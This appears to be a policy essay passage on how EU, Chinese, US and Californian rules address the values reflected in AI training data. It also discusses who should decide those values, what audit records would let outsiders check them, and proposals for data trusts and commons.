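Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring and welfare programs, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cooley also lists a date of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The original Act set that date for systems already on the market, so it may not apply to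 a new welfare program.

### Whether Article 10 reaches attitudes

Suppose an AI system for assessing welfare claims is trained on 100,000 past claims that caseworkers approved or rejected. Article 10 of the EU AI Act would require the developer to check that those claims resemble the claims people make now, and that the caseworkers' decisions did not discriminate, for example against disabled people. It would not require anyone to ask claimants how much accuracy they would give up for a faster decision, even though claimants and other people answer that question differently.

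There are some grounds for a broader reading. The EU AI Act's *Recital 67*, which explains the article, extends the demand for representative data to labels, and labels on contested questions record people's attitudes. A "behavioural" setting could include local customs. The best argument rests on the system's intended purpose. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as the use the developer specifies, including in promotional material. If a company advertises a program that marks essays as Czech teachers would, the program's data must be representative for that purpose, and grades from a few schools in Prague might not be enough.

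But according to the recital, the data rules are meant to ensure that high-risk systems perform as intended, safely and without unlawful discrimination. Developers must look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination. Neither the article nor the recital mentions opinions or values. The groups they mention are the people on whom the system will be used, who may differ from the public that pays for it.

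Article 10 seems to cover attitudes only when they affect whether a high-risk system does its stated job or treats people lawfully. If the essay program gave lower marks to pupils who defended a religious duty to care for parents, the graders' attitudes would be a discrimination problem. A developer could still comply fully without asking anyone about their values. Courts have not ruled on this because the duties don't apply yet.

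### Sensitive data for correcting bias

To test whether a system treats religious people unfairly, a developer may need to know who is religious, but European data protection law restricts the use of that information. The restricted categories also include ethnic origin, health, political opinions and philosophical beliefs, so they cover much of what a survey of values records. Article 4a of the EU AI Act, which replaced a paragraph of Article 10 in July 2026, allows the use of such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

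The developer must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and codes or similar measures protect people's identities.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The developer deletes the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
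- Written records explain why the work needed sensitive data.

The old paragraph applied only to developers of high-risk systems. The new article also allows developers of other systems and models, and organisations that use AI, to look for harmful bias under the same conditions, but does not require them to. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. But lawmakers restored the strict necessity test, which the Commission had proposed to loosen, as Cooley reports.

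Article 4a is of little help to a developer who wants an AI system to match public opinion. An assistant that leaves out Catholic views on family duty reflects Czechs less faithfully, but the omission does not obviously endanger anyone's safety or rights. A developer who needs to know raters' religion or politics will therefore usually need their explicit consent. Relying on consent also allows more outside checking, because Article 4a's ban on access by other parties seems to exclude an independent auditor.

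### What developers of general-purpose models must disclose

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, the kind behind most assistants. Its *Annex XI* requires developers to document the type and origin of their data, how they obtained, selected and filtered it, and how they looked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. Someone auditing a model's values could learn a lot from this documentation, but according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, it goes to the authorities and to companies that build on the model.

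The public gets a summary of training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary is meant to make training data more transparent and help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form. It covers public and private data sets, text collected from websites, user data and synthetic data, and how the developer respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. A developer could complete the form without disclosing who rated the model's answers or which opinions the text favoured. An exhaustive search found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none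 from a major provider. The Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027.

### China names the values

Chinese law requires generative AI services to uphold "socialist core values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, harmony and patriotism. National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) turned this requirement into detailed checks on data. A national standard with the same title (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) took effect in November 2025. It mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the process for registering them. The standard is formally a recommendation, and its American translators consider it unclear how far officials can enforce the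 stricter parts.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight of them count as violations of socialist core values:

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security or harming the national image
- separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
- terrorism or extremism
- ethnic hatred
- violence, obscenity or pornography
- false and harmful information
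- anything else that laws and regulations prohibit

The standard next lists nine kinds of discrimination, including by belief, gender, age and region. It therefore defines the official values by what a collection may not contain, and sets no target for how much text should express harmony or patriotism. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft companion standard as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. Its introduction to the translation says more bluntly that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China.

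| What is checked | Threshold in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|
| A sample from each source, before and after collection | at most 5% banned content |
| At least 4,000 items of each type of data, read by people | at least 96% acceptable |
| At least 10% of each type of data, scanned by software | at least 98% acceptable |
| A sample of the model's own answers | at least 90% acceptable |

The main text sets the 5 per cent limit and requires all the data to be filtered. The two checks on filtered data are in an appendix marked "for reference".

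A sample of 4,000 items can pass with 160 unacceptable ones. At the same rate, a collection of a billion documents would contain 40 million unacceptable ones. A collection in which 4.5 per cent of items were unacceptable would still pass the manual check by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The unacceptable documents could affect a model if they all concerned one subject, since Tice and colleagues greatly changed their models' behaviour with about 1 per cent of added text.

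An inspector can tell even less from the 3,840 acceptable items about whose values the model will learn. The sample would pass even if every item repeated the same government news scripts, which make a model's answers more favourable to the state. The standard calls for several sources in each language and a "reasonable" combination of domestic and foreign data, but it gives no proportions.

The limit on each source can also remove writing that nobody objects to. If 6 per cent of the posts on a carers' forum complained about the government in banned terms, the developer would have to reject the whole forum, including everything its members wrote about looking after their parents.

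The standard requires developers to train and examine raters, and raters can't review their own judgments. It sets no requirements for raters' ages, regions or opinions. The 2025 text drops two clauses from 2024. One required enough time for each rating task. The other barred information blocked under China's cybersecurity rules, although the list of risks would still exclude much of that information.

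However, the standard also requires developers to have at least 500 test questions that a model should not refuse, on subjects that include China's political system, beliefs and history. It does not require them to find out what Chinese people think, so a model could meet every threshold and still answer questions about divorce as Americans do. That possibility fits the results of Haslett and colleagues.

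### American purchasing rules and California's disclosure law

The United States government has relied on its power as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), explains how agencies must apply the order.

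Every new federal contract for a large language model must now address two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) as its example of an ideological dogma, but the memo omits it.

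The second principle covers only intentional judgments, so it wouldn't cover a lean like the one that models acquired from Alpaca. The memo also doesn't define a neutral answer. A model that gave each opinion as often as Americans hold it would take a partisan side in many conversations, while one that explained the main views would probably comply.

Agencies must request at least four things from vendors: an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad answers, and a "card" describing the model, system or data. They can also ask about filters, hidden instructions to the model, tests with paired political questions, training done abroad, and changes made to satisfy any other government. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

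Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the guidance relatively limited because it bans no particular model and mainly requires vendors to provide information. The guidance also exempts national security systems and models with free open-source licences. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms are fair. For example, vendors can choose easy political questions when they test their own models.

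Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, put the memo into effect there. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, such as its sources and how they cleaned it. The law does not regulate what the data contains, so a developer could disclose a one-sided collection and still comply.

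| Rule | What it covers | Whether it concerns values |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | High-risk systems | Only where attitudes affect performance, safety, rights or discrimination |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | General-purpose models | No, it requires disclosure |
| China's 2025 standard | Generative AI services for the public | Yes, it excludes content that conflicts with official values |
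| US purchasing memo | Language models that federal agencies buy | Yes, it forbids intentional partisan judgments |
| California's AB 2013 | Generative AI offered to Californians | No, it requires disclosure |

None of the five requires a developer to measure a population's values.

### Who should have the authority

These rules do not settle who should decide which values a model learns. China's standard gives that authority to the state, while Europe and California leave most of it with the developer. A third possibility is to measure the public's values and use those.

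**The state.** A legislature can bind every company at once and protect people who never chose to use a system, such as welfare claimants. In a democracy, voters can also remove it. But officials may use this power to protect themselves, and citizens would find this hard to notice because a model's answers don't show what was left out of its training data. Vague rules increase the risk by letting officials decide what counts as "harming the national image" or "ideological dogmas". State authority is easiest to defend when the state sets limits, such as a ban on discrimination, or chooses a system for its own offices.

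Developers have some claim to decide which values training data reflects, because somebody has to turn general principles into thousands of examples and developers know best what training does to a model. They can also correct faults quickly, and rival companies can offer different values to different customers. But Zhang and colleagues found that leading models mostly lean the same way, so customers have less choice than the number of companies suggests. A welfare claimant whose agency uses a model can't switch to a competitor. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid some subjects and flatter their users. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) object that the public has no say while companies collect web text and hire raters.

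**The public.** Measurement is the only one of the three that produces evidence about what the population thinks, and anyone with the questions can repeat it. If a government or a company claims that a model has the nation's values, a survey can test that claim. But people who answer a survey aren't giving instructions. A Czech who told an interviewer that children should care for their parents did not ask for a machine to repeat this to strangers. Surveys also measure small groups poorly, can record prejudice, and can't settle which rule to use for combining conflicting views.

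Each authority is better at some parts of the work than others, so it makes sense to divide the work among them. The law can set limits and require disclosure. A representative panel, informed by surveys, can decide how the system should handle contested questions, and the developer can carry out those decisions. If the developer thinks a decision is unsafe, it can refuse in writing, with reasons. Disputes will still arise, but outsiders will be able to see who decided what.

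### Records that let outsiders check

An outsider needs five kinds of record to trace a model's answer back to a decision:

- A datasheet answers standard questions about a data set, such as why someone made it, what it contains, how they collected it and who maintains it.
- Provenance records give the origin, date and permission for each document. If a model wrote the document, they also name that model and its instructions.
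- Rater records show how people were recruited, their traits and opinions as group totals, the instructions they received, and each judgment under a code.
- Filter records contain the exact rule, the passing score, and the share of each group's writing that passed.
- A decision log gives the date of each choice, the options, who decided, the reasons, any objections, and what would reopen the question.

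Documentation is often missing. Blankvoort and colleagues cite research by Liang and others, who found that only 44.2 per cent of models on the sharing platform Hugging Face had a model card.

China's standard has a useful method for checking provenance. An assessor draws at least 1,000 items at random from the data a developer collected itself and looks for a record of each item's time and source. The check fails if any record is missing. An auditor of values could do the same with 1,000 comparisons from the preference data, asking for the rater's code, the instructions, and the name of the model that wrote the answers.

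The record below is for an imaginary Czech assistant that answers questions about caring for older relatives. Everything in it is invented except the survey results.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Target population | Adults living in Czechia, with separate checks for people over 65 and family carers |
| Kind of match | The range of views by default, and a named perspective on request |
| Survey | World Values Survey, 2022: 16% agree strongly that children have a duty to care for an ill parent, 40% agree, 29% neither agree nor disagree, about 15% disagree |
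| Test before training | 41 of 200 replies described all the main views |
| Test after training | 158 of 200 replies did so |
| Text added | A carers' forum, two regional newspapers and parliamentary debates, all with written permission |
| Filter | Passed 45% of urban pages and 30% of rural ones. A lower passing score for rural pages raised their share to 44% |
| Written examples | 400 answers by 12 writers, with no text from other models |
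| Raters | 150 people, recruited by their answer to the survey question: 24, 60, 44 and 22. Of these, 38 have cared for a parent |
| Combining rule | Each rater counts equally, and the average rating decides. The panel rewrites any answer that one of the four opinion groups rates below 3 out of 10 |
| Decision of 14 September 2026 | Describe every view held by at least 10% of adults. The panel preferred this to a 20% threshold by 96 votes to 54 |
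| Objection | Developer's staff expect longer replies |
| To be reopened | When new survey results appear |
| Known gaps | Nine raters over 80, and no tests in Romani |
| Access | A university can search the text and the coded ratings on the developer's computers, and publish its findings without permission |

A critic reading this page could learn from the decision log that the September vote kept a minority view in the replies. The critic could also put other survey questions to the panel, repeat the 200 test questions, or argue that rural pages should not have a separate passing score.

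The developer could also have made up the figures, so an auditor needs the right to draw samples from the underlying files. Before training, the developer can publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This would expose a later substitution, but it can't prove that the model trained on those files and no others. The developer may have to merge small groups in the public version so that nobody can identify any of the nine raters over 80.

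### Trusts and commons

Developers write most of these records themselves and decide who sees them. A separate body could hold the data instead and make access depend on how developers behave.

Chan and colleagues propose that a country such as the United States or Britain set up a national public trust to manage training data, both text from the web and the judgments of paid raters. As in an ordinary trust, the trustees would have to act only in the interests of the people they represent. The trust would collect the data, license them to commercial developers for a share of revenue, and check that those developers used no other training data. It could require audits and spend the money on artists or on people who lose work to AI. The case for acting together is that one person who withholds their writing has no bargaining power, because a few documents make no difference to a large model.

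The proposal is mainly about money and power, and would need changes before it could govern values. Chan and colleagues want a board with varied perspectives that reports to the legislature, but they defer its rules, which would determine whose values the trust served. A government could also use a single national gatekeeper for web text to censor. Developers already have their own copies of much of the web.

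Chan and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses: the trust would need political effort, and models are writing more training data. The second has become more serious since 2023. The developers of LLM-jp-4 used no human raters for their preference data, so a trust that controlled human judgments would have had no power over that stage.

A commons is a looser arrangement in which a community manages a shared resource under its own rules. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) applies the idea to training data through six principles: share as much as the necessary restrictions allow, document the data, respect the choices of the people who made or appear in them, protect the resource from exploitation, maintain its quality, and give it a trusted institution with a role for the community. Access can be open, as with Wikipedia, or controlled, as with HathiTrust,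 a library collection that lets researchers analyse works by computer without giving them the books to read.

Tarkowski and Warso count Dolma as a data set that follows their principles, and its openness made the audits of its text possible. But its contributors are not a representative sample of the population, and the people whose writing is in Dolma did not vote on what to include. Openness also has a drawback that Tarkowski and Warso call the "paradox of open". Large companies gain the most from free data because they have the most computing power, and an open commons has no way to exclude them.

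A smaller trust looks more workable than either proposal in full. It could run the rater panel and keep the coded judgments and the decision log, without managing web text. Preference data are tiny next to pretraining text, training on them can override what a model learned in earlier stages, and PRISM's modest wage bill suggests that a public body could afford to collect them. Some trustees could be chosen by lot from the target population for fixed terms. A different organisation should audit the trust, because a body that chose the raters would have reason to approve of the result.

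The trust's power would depend on whether developers needed the panel's judgments. If they could use another model's judgments instead without losing anything, they could ignore the trust. A government could give them a reason to use the panel by buying only systems trained with its feedback, much as American agencies now attach conditions to their contracts. If a developer broke the terms, the trust could withhold new judgments from the developer's next model, but it could not remove the old ones from a model already trained.
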